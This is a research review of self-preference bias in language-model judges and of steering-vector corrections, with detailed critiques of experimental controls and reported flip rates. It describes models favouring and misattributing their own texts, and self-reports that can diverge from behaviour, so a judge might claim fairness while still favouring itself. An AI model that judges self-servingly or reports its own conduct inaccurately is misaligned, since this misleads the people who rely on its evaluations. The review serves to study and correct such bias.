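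Balancing the pairs by the gold judges' verdicts may not be enough, because a self-favoring judge overrates its own losing texts. Its network may represent those texts as good even where the gold judges disagree. The researcher can also ask the judge to rate each text, then match the pairs on those ratings.

Models' judgments of quality and authorship are closely linked. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, asked models which of two texts they had written, then used a nearly identical prompt to ask which was better. Across models, the answers to one question accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the answers to the other, depending on the kind of text. Models recognized their own writing almost perfectly when the other writer was a much weaker model. They did worse than chance against stronger models because they tended to claim the better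 text as their own.

Some self-recognition seems to remain after accounting for quality. St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy in the pairwise test against an equally strong writer, and 21 of 23 model configurations were above chance. But they measured strength by ratings from human votes on a public leaderboard, and two models with equal ratings can still differ in how well they summarize an article or write code.

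### Length, position and format

Longer texts give a judge more to evaluate, and their length can reveal who wrote them, as it did in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference grew with length on both health questions and programming problems. If the model's own texts are longer on average, a vector built from them will probably encode length too.

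Activations can encode an option's position in the prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks. They saved the activations at the end of the user's message and copied them into a second run with the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice about 84% of the time. When they replaced both tasks in the second run with unrelated ones, the copied activations still reversed the choice about 31% of the time. The activations therefore partly encoded a slot, such as "the second one". Researchers often build judge vectors from activations near this point in the prompt, so if the judge's own text is in the second slot more often, the vector will encode the slot.

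The formatting around a text can also give away its source. If a researcher took the model's own texts from its earlier turns in a conversation and put the other texts in the user's message, the vector would separate assistant turns from user turns, regardless of who wrote the words. St. Amand and colleagues showed models the candidate texts in both formats and found that recognition was generally less accurate when the texts appeared as the assistant's earlier turns. They also swapped the order of each pair and, for single texts, the words that stood for "mine" and "not mine". Both swaps are worth copying because an answer-letter effect remained in the self-recognition vector.

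### Predictability

A model usually finds its own text easier to predict than other text, so what looks like self-preference may be a preference for predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* tests this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For each of nine open-weight judges, it compares the judge's own outputs with other models' outputs, using only the quarter of texts that the judge found easiest to predict. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the result was 1.48 for programming problems and 1.03 for health questions. Predictability could therefore explain nearly all of the effect on health questions, but not on programming problems.

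Self-preference was also stronger when the judge recognized the text as its own, reaching 1.88 on the programming problems. This is consistent with recognition causing the bias, but models tend to label texts they rate highly as their own, so splitting the texts by recognition may also split them by perceived quality.

G.'s study of personas in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which found that the Assistant claimed a librarian's summaries but not a pirate's, shows how closely predictability and authorship claims can go together. It measures predictability by entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token:

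H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of each possible next token y. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 2.30 when ten are. G. averaged it over the tokens of each summary, once with the model as the Assistant and once with the model as the persona p that had written the summary. The gap between the two is

ΔH = H_Assistant(text by p) − H_p(text by p)

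A large gap means the text is much harder for the Assistant to predict than for its writer. Across 22 personas, the Assistant claimed the text less often when the gap was larger (correlation −0.81). The gap also rises with the distance between the personas' activations, and that distance correlated about as strongly with the claims (−0.88). These correlations therefore can't establish which of the two the model relies on, if either.

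Predictability can't fully explain which text Llama claims to have written. Llama can predict memorized passages from Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence with very low entropy, yet its probability of claiming to have written them was near zero. Adding such passages to the "other" set when building a vector would help separate authorship from predictability.

The model also labeled its own summaries as not its own when G. generated them with so much randomness that they no longer resembled its usual writing. A "self" vector built from these labels would therefore represent the Assistant's usual writing, not everything the model has produced.

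### The Assistant as a point of comparison

The Assistant still had a special role when the model judged authorship as another character. When playing the pirate, the model gave an average probability of 0.97 that it had written the dragon's summaries, but when playing the dragon, it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's. A symmetric measure of how similar the two characters are can't explain this difference.

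For characters far from the Assistant, the best predictor was how much more predictable the text was under the character than under the Assistant. G. also tried each of the other 22 personas in place of the Assistant in this comparison. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. He speculates that the model implicitly compares two explanations, "my character wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this".

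He also steered the model along a direction associated with entropy, in roughly the first third of its layers, while it judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 written by people. The table gives the approximate probability that the model claimed to have written a summary.

| Tokens steered | Own summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| All, toward low entropy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
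| All, toward high entropy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only those before the summary, toward low entropy | Little change | 0.71 |
| Only the summary, strongly in either direction | 0.06 | Stayed low |

Most of the effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. Steering the summary never made the model claim to have written a human text, and it made the model deny writing its own text whether G. added or subtracted the vector. A researcher who tried only one sign would see authorship claims fall from 0.85 to 0.06 and might conclude that the vector had removed the model's sense of authorship. The same fall with the opposite sign suggests that the steering had damaged the model's processing of the text.

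Ackerman and Panickssery had more success steering the judged text, using a different vector and a smaller Llama model. A vector that works on the candidate texts in one model may therefore need to be applied at different positions in another. In both cases, both adding and subtracting the vector helps distinguish a change in attribution from damage to the model.

### Preferences depend on the persona

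If the Assistant is the reference for authorship, it might also be the source of the model's preferences, including any preference for itself. Gilg and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training linear probes (weighted sums of an activation's entries) that predicted how much Gemma-3-27B preferred each of 6,000 tasks, as inferred from its choices between pairs of tasks.

The researchers measured preferences for the default Assistant and six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. The probe trained on the Assistant also partly predicted the other personas' preferences. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the probe's predictions from the evil persona's activations correlated at +0.24 with that persona's preferences. The personas therefore share part of the representation, even when their preferences differ.

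The probes' predictions were also biased toward the preferences of the persona they were trained on. For example, a probe trained on the mathematician would tend to overestimate how much the slacker likes proofs. Gilg and colleagues tested all 30 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, leaving out the Assistant. After controlling for the test persona's actual preferences, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they also controlled for the training persona's preferences, the predictions most resembled those of the mathematician, followed by the Assistant and two other personas at about the same level, so the probes showed no special bias toward the Assistant.

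This is compatible with G.'s result, because the two studies test different judgments. A model playing a pirate can judge whether it wrote a text by comparing the text with what the Assistant would have written, but it needs only the pirate's preferences to choose between doing a proof and a poem. A model could therefore use the Assistant as a fixed reference for authorship and still evaluate tasks according to its current persona. The studies also used different models, Llama and Gemma, and neither tested for both patterns in the same model.

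The same prompt may affect a judge's authorship vector and merit vector differently. If a developer builds a merit vector from the default Assistant but tells the judge to act as a strict referee, the vector may still reflect the Assistant's tastes. The developer should therefore build and test the vector under the prompt the judge will use.

Training a character into the weights may change even more. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to act as a sadist and found almost no transfer between its preferences and the default Assistant's, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. A vector built before fine-tuning therefore needs to be tested again afterward.

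One of their controls would be especially useful for testing a self direction. They trained a second probe on the output of a separate text-encoding model, which could show how much can be predicted from the wording of the conversation alone. Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma's activations reversed its usual ranking of harmless responses above harmful ones, but the text encoder's probe did not. If a separate encoder can distinguish a judge's own texts from others as well as the judge's activations can, the supposed self direction may encode only style.

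### What a model reports and what it does

A developer could also check a correction by asking the judge whether it favors its own work. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this check in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured both the risks the models took in a card game and a balloon game and the risk-taking they reported in two questionnaires.

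They built vectors from four kinds of material and compared each with random vectors. The table gives the median effect, measured in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. They counted an effect as real if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 on the personality questionnaire, 33.4 on the risk questionnaire |
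| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors built from descriptions of character changed what the models reported about themselves but not what they did, and vectors built from the models' own choices did the reverse. Only vectors built from task instructions changed both, partly because of how the instructions were worded. For example, "flip as many cards as possible" encourages a model to favor large numbers as well as take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve vectors for shortcuts of this kind and removed their components from the steering vectors. Afterward, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behavior, while the choice vectors kept 74%.

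Combining a vector that increased risky behavior with the reverse of one that increased reported risk-taking, or the other way around, moved behavior and self-report in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. An intervention could likewise make a judge describe itself as fair while it kept choosing its own text.

The experiments concern risk, not self-favoring, but they are relevant to building a vector for a judge. A persona vector starts from a description such as "an AI-favoring assistant", which resembles the descriptions that changed only self-reports. Pairs of the judge's own verdicts may be a better source, but the resulting vector may not transfer well to other tasks, since the vectors from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. Either way, the developer has to measure verdicts and not rely on the judge's self-reports.

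### Separate vectors for separate tasks

A model's knowledge of its own habits may also be split up by task. Betley and colleagues showed that a model fine-tuned to make risky choices can describe itself as risk-seeking without being trained to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that produces this behavioral self-awareness in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

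They used a low-rank adapter, which leaves a model's weight matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it. At rank 1 the addition is a column of numbers B multiplied by a row of numbers A. For an input x, the layer computes

h = Wx + c·B(A·x)

where c is a fixed scale. Since A·x is a single number, the adapter always adds a multiple of the same vector B, which makes it closely related to a steering vector. One such adapter in one layer was enough for the model to describe its risky choices correctly in every test response. For a model trained to write insecure code, the rate was 85%. A single steering vector, applied without the adapter, did about as well, at 100% and 87%.

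Bozoukov and colleagues then trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on risky choices and one on insecure code, and compared the vectors. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Applying the vectors from one task to the other produced correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model represents the tasks separately and has no unified self-awareness. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) adds that this kind of self-awareness weakens when the trained behavior appears only after a trigger.

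The conclusion depends on what the vectors encode. One test question requires a one-word answer about whether the model prefers risk or safety, so a vector that only makes the word "risk" more likely would pass as a self-awareness vector. Such a vector would also fail to transfer to questions about code. The weak transfer is therefore evidence against a single general mechanism for self-awareness, but it doesn't show whether the vectors encode several forms of self-knowledge or several learned answers.

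Self-preference varies by task too. On open-ended instructions, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own losing answers 6.8 percentage points more often than other models' losing answers, according to Roytburg and colleagues. On reading-comprehension questions, it picked its own wrong answers 7.6 points less often. A vector that corrected the first bias could worsen the second.

### Different vectors with the same effect

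Suppose a vector passes every test so far and reliably reduces self-preference. It could still be one of many that do the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For small steering strengths, the change in the model's output is approximately

Δo = αJv

where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0, and v + v₀ works exactly as well as v. Behavior alone can't reveal which of the two the network uses.

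For example, if the later layers respond only to the first entry of a two-entry activation, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same effect, since both add 1 to that entry. Yet their cosine similarity is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so they point in largely opposite directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for different vectors with equivalent effects in a Llama and a Qwen model, testing five traits such as politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they built one vector from the difference of averages and another from the direction of greatest variation. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 also made little difference. These tests reveal little if the steering is weak, because any two vectors that barely affect the output will look equivalent. Adding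 a vector of length 1 is also a small change if the original vector is much longer.

The algebra still holds, and it weakens any argument based on cosine similarity alone. The probes that Gilg and colleagues trained on different personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, yet probes trained on one persona predicted the preferences of others. Bozoukov and colleagues' transfer test is therefore better evidence of separate representations than the low similarity of their vectors.

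Steering with a vector can change a behavior that does not depend on that vector. Gilg and colleagues added their preference vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, which moved Gemma's probability of choosing a task from about 0.01 to 0.99. But when they removed the direction from the network entirely, the model made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice is spread over many other directions, so removing this one has little effect.

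Probes retrained after the direction was removed could still predict preferences for tasks similar to those in their training set, even after several rounds of removal. But their accuracy on unseen topics collapsed after the first round. So the original direction carried most of the general signal, and the rest seemed to be specific to particular topics. The same test on a judge would show whether removing the self direction had removed the self signal or left copies of it in other directions.

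### A checklist of controls

Random vectors are the usual starting point. They must have the same length as the steering vector and enter at the same layers and tokens, since any large enough push will change some verdicts. The researcher can express the result as

z = (effect of the vector − average effect of random vectors) / standard deviation of the random effects

Suppose the vector cuts illegitimate self-preference by 12 points, while random vectors cut it by 1 point on average with a standard deviation of 2. Then z = (12 − 1)/2 = 5.5, which would exceed the threshold of 3.5 that Kocielnik and colleagues used. But a vector for length or politeness could also exceed it, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost anything the network represents. Comparing the vector with vectors for other biases is therefore a harder test than comparing it with random ones.

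If changing the authorship label doesn't affect the judge's verdicts without steering, this test can't show whether steering reduces the label's effect. A false label may also have no effect because the judge recognizes the text, so the test works best with texts that the judge identifies as its own about half the time.

| Control | How to run it | What passing looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Apply many of them at the same layers and tokens as the self vector | The self vector reduces illegitimate self-preference far more than the random vectors do |
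| Vectors for other biases | Build vectors for length, position, friendly style and general quality, then remove their components from the self vector | Most of the effect remains, and the other vectors do not reduce self-preference as much |
| Unrelated tasks | Steer while the model solves arithmetic problems or judges pairs that contain none of its own text | Accuracy and verdicts stay nearly the same |
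| Own text against another AI's and a human's | Match the texts on quality and length, show both orders, and include pairs of AI and human text that the judge did not write | Excess preference for the judge's own text falls against both rivals, and its choices between the other AI and the human do not change |
| Identical text with the label swapped | Present the same words once as the judge's own and once as another writer's | The projection onto the self vector follows the label, and steering reduces the label's effect on the verdict |
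| A fresh probe after removal | Remove the direction, train a new probe for authorship, and test it on new topics | The new probe does no better than chance, and the judge's illegitimate self-preference falls |

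## What steering has done to self-preference in model judges

Some of the same researchers had run a simpler version of the Llama steering experiment earlier in 2025. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 news articles, each with one summary by Llama and one by GPT-3.5, and asked which summary was better. They showed every pair in both orders and kept the pairs where Llama confidently chose the same summary both times. Llama preferred its own summary 77.5% of the time.

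The researchers had no gold judges yet, so they estimated how often Llama's summaries were better by comparing the two models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama scored slightly lower. This is weak evidence, because a model can know less about law or chemistry and still write better summaries. Exam scores also can't show which of Llama's votes for itself were mistakes.

### One vector out of 320

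The researchers built the vectors by contrasting Llama's activations when it voted for itself with its activations when it voted for GPT-3.5. They did this at all 32 layers and at each of the last ten tokens, which gave 320 vectors. They then removed a "nuisance" component for answer words such as "A" and "B" from each vector, as Ackerman and Panickssery had done for self-recognition. They computed this component for each layer by averaging the differences between the words in several such pairs.

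Averaging the nuisance directions before removing them can leave some of their effect in the steering vector. Suppose the difference between "A" and "B" lies along the first of three coordinates, and the difference between "Yes" and "No" lies along the second. The average then points along (1, 1, 0). Removing the component along this average from a steering vector of (3, 1, 2) leaves (1, −1, 2), which still pushes the model toward "A" and away from "Yes". Removing the two differences separately would leave (0, 0, 2). Neither method removes the effect of a summary's quality, length or style.

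Four of the 320 vectors looked promising. Adding those from layers 14, 15 and 16 made Llama favor itself more, but subtracting them did not make it favor itself less. Only the layer 12 vector worked in both directions. Adding it at a strength of 18 turned about 85% of Llama's votes for GPT-3.5 into votes for itself, but subtracting it undid only about 26% of the votes the researchers counted as biased.

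In 1,000 pairs with the original split, flipping 26% of Llama's 775 votes for itself would change about 200 votes and lower its share from 77.5% to roughly 57%. That is closer to even, but without a verdict on each pair, nobody can tell whether those 200 votes were undeserved. The researchers also chose the vector and its strength by how many votes they flipped. The best of several hundred candidates usually does a little worse on new data, so both percentages may be too high.

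### Adding gold judges

Barzdukas and colleagues had both models summarize each article in one sentence of at most 30 words. The gold judges preferred Llama's summary in 48% of pairs. Llama then judged the pairs under two prompts. The "unaware" prompt did not mention who had written the summaries, and its answer options were "1" and "2". The "aware" prompt labeled one summary as Llama's own, and its answer options were "Mine" and "Other".

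Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary was 0.52 under the unaware prompt, which did not identify that summary, and 0.72 under the aware prompt, which did. These probabilities exceeded the gold judges' by 4 and 24 percentage points, respectively. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because the aware prompt also told Llama to consider its own writing preferences. A model that follows that instruction may favor its own style without being a biased judge of quality.

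The researchers built a contrastive vector and an optimized vector for each prompt. They trained the optimized vectors on the fifth of cases where Llama was most likely to pick its own summary even though the gold judges preferred GPT-3.5's. The target answer in these cases was always GPT-3.5's summary, so a vector could reduce the training error just by making Llama reject its own.

They compared the vectors with two other remedies. One was a system prompt that warned Llama about self-preference but told it to pick its own summary if that was objectively better. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. For DPO, they used the gold judges' verdicts under the unaware prompt, with examples of all three outcomes. The table gives the flip rates they report.

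| Remedy | Illegitimate self-preference (higher is better) | Unbiased agreement (lower is better) | Legitimate self-preference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning (DPO) | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Optimized vector, aware | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Contrastive vector, aware | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Optimized vector, unaware | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
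| Contrastive vector, unaware | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

The first row makes little sense if its numbers are flip rates. The warning would then have changed none of Llama's undeserved votes for itself but reversed every deserved one, along with 88% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5. The last two numbers may instead be the shares of correct votes that Llama kept, which is how the paper defines stability. If so, the warning had almost no effect. The row for the optimized vector under the aware prompt has a similar pattern and may contain the same mistake, because a vector trained to favor GPT-3.5's summaries is unlikely to turn 83% of votes for GPT-3.5 into votes for Llama.

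The paper's text confirms that the numbers for the contrastive vectors are flip rates. In a workshop abstract, Barzdukas and colleagues call the loss of correct verdicts a "countervailing instability". The paper does not state whether the pairs used to produce the vectors also counted toward the flip rates. If they did, 97% could overstate how well the vectors would work on new pairs.

### What the flips do to accuracy

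The flip rates apply to three separate groups of pairs, so their effect on the judge's overall accuracy depends on the size of each group. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, 300 are illegitimate self-preference, 300 are legitimate self-preference and 400 are unbiased agreement. Without a remedy, Llama would be right on the last two groups, or 700 pairs.

The contrastive vector for the aware prompt corrects 0.97 × 300 = 291 mistakes. It also reverses 0.93 × 300 = 279 correct votes for Llama and 0.20 × 400 = 80 for GPT-3.5. The number of correct votes falls to 700 + 291 − 279 − 80 = 632. The table repeats the calculation for the other rows whose figures are clearly flip rates, and adds a judge that always picks GPT-3.5's summary.

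| Judge | Mistakes corrected (of 300) | Deserved votes for Llama kept (of 300) | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 kept (of 400) | Correct votes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Fine-tuning (DPO) | 147 | 267 | 368 | 782 |
| Contrastive vector, aware | 291 | 21 | 320 | 632 |
| Contrastive vector, unaware | 291 | 39 | 308 | 638 |
| Optimized vector, unaware | 291 | 159 | 200 | 650 |
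| Always picks GPT-3.5 | 300 | 0 | 400 | 700 |

All three vectors make the judge less accurate than it was before, and less accurate than the judge that reads nothing. Fine-tuning corrects only half as many mistakes but does far less damage. The fine-tuned judge had an advantage, though, because the researchers trained it on verdicts from the same gold judges they used to score it.

The bias also changes direction in this example. With the aware contrastive vector, undeserved votes for Llama fall from 300 to 89, of which 80 are new votes from the agreement group. Undeserved votes against Llama rise from 0 to 279. The steered judge votes for GPT-3.5 in 93% of the pairs where Llama's summary is better, but in only 87% of the pairs where GPT-3.5's is better.

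To find when the aware contrastive vector improves accuracy, let b be the number of illegitimate self-preferences, l the number of legitimate ones and a the number of unbiased agreements. Steering corrects 0.97b mistakes and creates 0.93l + 0.20a new ones, so accuracy rises only if

0.97b > 0.93l + 0.20a

In the example, the left side is 291 and the right side is 359. If l and a are equal, steering helps overall only when more than about 37% of all verdicts are illegitimate self-preference. For fine-tuning, with rates of 0.49, 0.11 and 0.08, the threshold is about 16%.

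This condition treats all mistakes as equally harmful. In preference tuning, an undeserved vote for the judge's own text may do more harm, because training then spreads the judge's habits to another model. If each such vote is k times as harmful as an undeserved vote against the judge, steering changes the total harm in the example from 300k to 89k + 279, which is a reduction when k is greater than about 1.32. A developer who weights mistakes this way could reasonably accept a less accurate judge, although fine-tuning would still result in less total harm than steering until k reached about 2.6.

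The calculations also assume that the gold judges are right. When Barzdukas and colleagues checked 283 of the votes by hand, people agreed with the gold judges in 90.5% of the unbiased agreements and 84.7% of the legitimate self-preferences, but in only 43.8% of the illegitimate ones. So in more than half of the supposedly biased cases, people did not share the gold judges' preference for GPT-3.5's summary. The figures imply that this group contained between 31 and 62 pairs, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

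Suppose the human verdicts are correct, every disagreement is a vote for the other summary, and steering flips votes at the same rate whichever summary people prefer. Under these assumptions, unsteered Llama is right in about 785 of the 1,000 hypothetical pairs. Fine-tuning lowers that to 718, and the aware contrastive vector lowers it to 490. Which remedy looks best, and whether any of them helps, depends heavily on whose verdicts are treated as correct, because the gold judges and people often disagree.

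### Less bias, or fewer votes for itself

The contrastive vectors changed undeserved and deserved votes for the judge's own text at nearly the same rate. Under the aware prompt, they changed 97% of the undeserved votes and 93% of the deserved ones, and under the unaware prompt, 97% and 87%. A vector that removed only bias would have changed only the undeserved votes, but these vectors mostly pushed votes away from Llama's summary regardless of its quality.

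One of the paper's arguments for steering is that it moved Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary toward the gold judges' 0.48. But the average can move closer to theirs even if the verdicts get worse. Under the unaware prompt, Llama's average was 0.52 before steering, so reversing every verdict would have brought the average to 0.48 while getting most pairs wrong.

The vector could also represent the answer word itself. Under the aware prompt, the judge answers "Mine" to vote for Llama's summary and "Other" to vote against it, so the contrast between biased and unbiased votes can capture the difference between those words. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that vectors built from labeled examples can capture a preference for an output label instead of the intended meaning, especially when labels and outcomes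 are correlated. That can't be the whole explanation, because the vector built under the unaware prompt flipped votes at similar rates, even though that prompt uses "1" and "2" as answers and the researchers showed the summaries in both orders.

Barzdukas and colleagues also report that order bias obscured the signal for the contrastive vectors, even after they discarded pairs where the verdict followed the position. That bias might help explain why 20% to 23% of correct votes for GPT-3.5 became votes for Llama, which a simple push away from Llama would not cause.

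A vector can control a judge's choices without representing the self. Gilg and colleagues found a preference vector in Gemma-3-27B that controlled the model's choice between a harmful and a harmless task about as strongly as its choice between other tasks. When they subtracted the vector strongly enough from one of two harmless tasks, the model always chose the other. Adding it to one task made the model only slightly more likely to choose that task. Random vectors of the same strength had no effect. Comparing a vector with random ones would therefore not show whether it represents self-preference or preference in general.

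A flip rate of 97% is also unusually high for this kind of correction. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tests directions for biases in which a cue in the prompt changes a model's answer, using data that played no part in building each direction. Subtracting the direction restored 7% to 20% of the changed answers, while random directions restored fewer than 5%. The two experiments differ in their tasks and steering strengths, but the 7% to 20% range is a better guide to what a direction might do on new material.

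Even successfully removing a bias may not make a judge more accurate. In tests on 41 judges, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found a direction for length bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers. Removing it changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, meaning the judges slightly favored shorter answers. Their agreement with human verdicts stayed the same.

### One direction or several

Barzdukas and colleagues interpret the damage to correct verdicts as evidence that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear representation. They suggest that illegitimate self-preference may lie along one direction and the two kinds of correct verdict along others. That is possible, but a single direction for the judge's vote would also produce most of the results for the contrastive vectors.

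To see why, suppose the activation just before the verdict contains two parts, besides whatever all pairs share. One is +p if Llama is about to vote for its own summary and −p if it is about to vote for GPT-3.5's. The other is +q if Llama's summary is better and −q if it is worse. The three outcomes then look like this:

| Outcome | Activation |
|---|---|
| Illegitimate self-preference | p − q |
| Legitimate self-preference | p + q |
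| Unbiased agreement | −p − q |

A contrastive vector is the average activation for the unbiased votes minus the average for the biased ones. If all the unbiased votes are agreements, the vector is (−p − q) − (p − q) = −2p, which means "vote for the other summary". Adding it reverses votes for Llama, whether or not they are deserved, and leaves votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. If all the unbiased votes are legitimate self-preferences, the vector is (p + q) − (p − q) = 2q, which means "Llama's summary is better". If the unbiased votes include both kinds, the vector is a mixture of −2p and 2q. The vector doesn't isolate bias in any of these cases, because the model contains no separate direction for it.

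The optimized vector for the unaware prompt fits this account less well. It flipped 97% of the undeserved votes but only 47% of the deserved ones, so it did affect them differently. But it also flipped 50% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. Choosing verdicts by coin toss would flip about half of the correct votes in both groups. The vector may have reversed verdicts on the kind of case it was trained on and randomized the rest.

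Researchers could test the two explanations by changing only the author, using examples from the control that Roytburg and colleagues designed for measuring self-preference. In one set, Llama votes for its own losing summary. In the other, it votes for another model's losing summary against the same rival. Llama's vote and the gold judges' verdict are the same in both sets, so subtracting the averages cancels p and q and leaves a vector related to authorship. If that vector corrected undeserved votes for Llama and left the deserved ones alone, that would be good evidence for a separate direction.

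The same control could show whether the existing vectors correct self-preference or ordinary errors. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own losing answers 39.1% of the time, 6.8 percentage points more than the control. If the news summaries followed the same pattern, only about one in six of the "biased" votes would reflect a preference for Llama's own text. The rest would be ordinary errors, and a vector that flipped them would be reversing bad guesses.

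### Unchanged answers with different labels

Comparing two summaries always raises the question of which is better. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, largely avoided this question by keeping an answer's content the same and changing its presentation. They asked seven judges to score single answers from 1 to 10, using 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. For each answer, they wrote a favorable and an unfavorable version of each of seven cues. The table gives the average scores from Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers an average of 5.84.

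| Cue | Favorable version | Score | Unfavorable version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" before the answer | 5.85 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | 5.46 |
| Bandwagon | Most reviewers liked it | 5.38 | Most reviewers disliked it | 4.28 |
| Authority | Added citations | 5.86 | Notes that citations are missing | 5.05 |
| Refinement | Note that it was carefully revised | 6.61 | Note that nobody reviewed it | 5.27 |
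| Diversity | Note on the author's social identity | 5.65 | Note that the author is an extremist | 4.90 |
| Verbosity | Slightly longer wording | 6.00 | Shorter wording | 5.24 |
| Sentiment | More scholarly tone | 6.01 | More emotional tone | 5.77 |

Unfavorable cues lowered scores much more than favorable ones raised them, and one favorable cue, a note about approving reviewers, lowered scores. A judge could reasonably treat some of these cues as evidence, so Xu and colleagues asked people to rate answers with and without each of the seven cues except prestige. Their ratings barely changed.

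The prestige cue is the closest to self-preference, but Llama was scoring an answer with another model's name on it, not its own. The name "GPT-4" made almost no difference. A researcher could use the same design to test self-preference by putting Llama's name before an answer in one version and another model's name before the same answer in the other. Any difference in the scores would then come from the name.

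A researcher could run a similar test on Barzdukas and colleagues' summaries by sometimes swapping the labels. Suppose that Llama chose its own summary 72% of the time with the correct labels (the real figure) and 44% of the time with the labels swapped (an invented one). Half the difference, 14 points, would be the effect of the label. The midpoint, 58%, would reflect Llama's preference for the text itself, whether for its quality, for its style or because Llama recognized it.

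### Steering the scores in both directions

Xu and colleagues built their vectors from answers whose score fell by at least two points when they added an unfavorable cue. They compared the activations with and without the cue at the last token before the score. Adding the resulting vector while Llama scored an ordinary answer lowered the score as if the cue were there. The next table shows how many points the scores moved for four of the cues. It also shows the effect of using another cue's vector, and of random vectors with the same length at the same layer.

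| Unfavorable cue | Its own vector | Vectors for other cues | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Refinement | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Across all the steered cues, the matching vector had about 6 to 11 times the effect of a random one. Vectors for other cues (middle column) fell between the two, so the biases seem to share part of their representation but not all of it. If every vector simply lowered the score, the vectors for other cues would have worked as well as the matching one. If the biases had nothing in common, those vectors would have done no better than random ones. The same swap would be a good test of self-preference, with one vector built from undeserved votes for the judge's own text, another built from deserved votes, and each applied to the other group.

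Subtracting a cue's vector undid 52% to 62% of the shift that the cue had caused in the judge's scores, across the three cues that Xu and colleagues tested. Having a language model rewrite the answer in neutral terms undid 9% to 15%. On answers not used to compute the vector, steering undid 45% to 54%. The corrected scores still ranked many answers differently from the original scores. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order, was 0.67 for the bandwagon cue and about 0.8 for the other two.

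Xu and colleagues present this steering as a way to test causes, not as a remedy. They subtracted the vectors only for answers they already knew the judge had marked down, so the experiment doesn't show what the correction does to fair scores, where steering did the most damage in the experiment on Llama's summaries. They also did not steer the prestige cue, so there is no result for a label that names the author.

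Their data bear on whether there is one direction or several. For five of the cues, they examined how the activation shifted from one answer to the next. The main direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation, and the top five together accounted for 84% to 89%. Even so, steering along a single direction had a large effect. Self-preference could likewise have several dimensions and still respond to one vector, so a high flip rate doesn't show how many it has.

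### Predicting an unfair score

The same directions can help identify unfair scores without steering. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama's projections onto the bias directions at each layer to predict when an unfavorable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Part of the test set came from three benchmarks not used in training. On that part, the classifier had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it would rank a random unfair case above a random fair one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, given only the text, had an AUC of 0.63 on the full test set.

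A more complex classifier did better than the simple projections on familiar benchmarks, scoring 0.93, but fell to 0.75 on the new ones. The projections transferred better, which suggests that they capture something about the judge's bias beyond the subject of the questions.

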